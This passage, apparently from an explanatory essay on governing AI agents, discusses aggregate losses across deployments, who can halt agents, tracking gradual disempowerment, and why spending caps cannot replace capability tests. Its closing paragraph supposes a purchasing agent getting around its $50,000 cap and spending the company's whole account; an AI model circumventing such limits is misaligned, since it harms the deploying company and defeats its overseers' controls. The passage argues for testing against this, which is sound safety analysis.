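Somebody would also have to add up the exposure across deployments. If 1,000 companies used the same purchasing agent and the same fault affected all of them, an exposure of $30,000 each would total $30 million. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can stop all the agents only in the first type. In the other two, a threshold needs an agreement about who collects the records and who can halt the agents. The flash crash is a reason to test connected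 systems together as well, because their combined losses may not equal the sum of their individual losses.

Limits on individual deployments might not prevent gradual disempowerment, since each delegation could be small and harmless on its own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking society-wide measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. These measures would show a trend but not the point at which it became dangerous, so a government would still have to choose a limit and decide what to do when the economy reached it.

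Deployment thresholds can't replace capability tests, because they assume that the agent stays within its limits. A $50,000 cap works for a purchasing agent that can't alter the ordering software. If the agent could find a way around the cap, it could spend as much as the company's bank account allowed.
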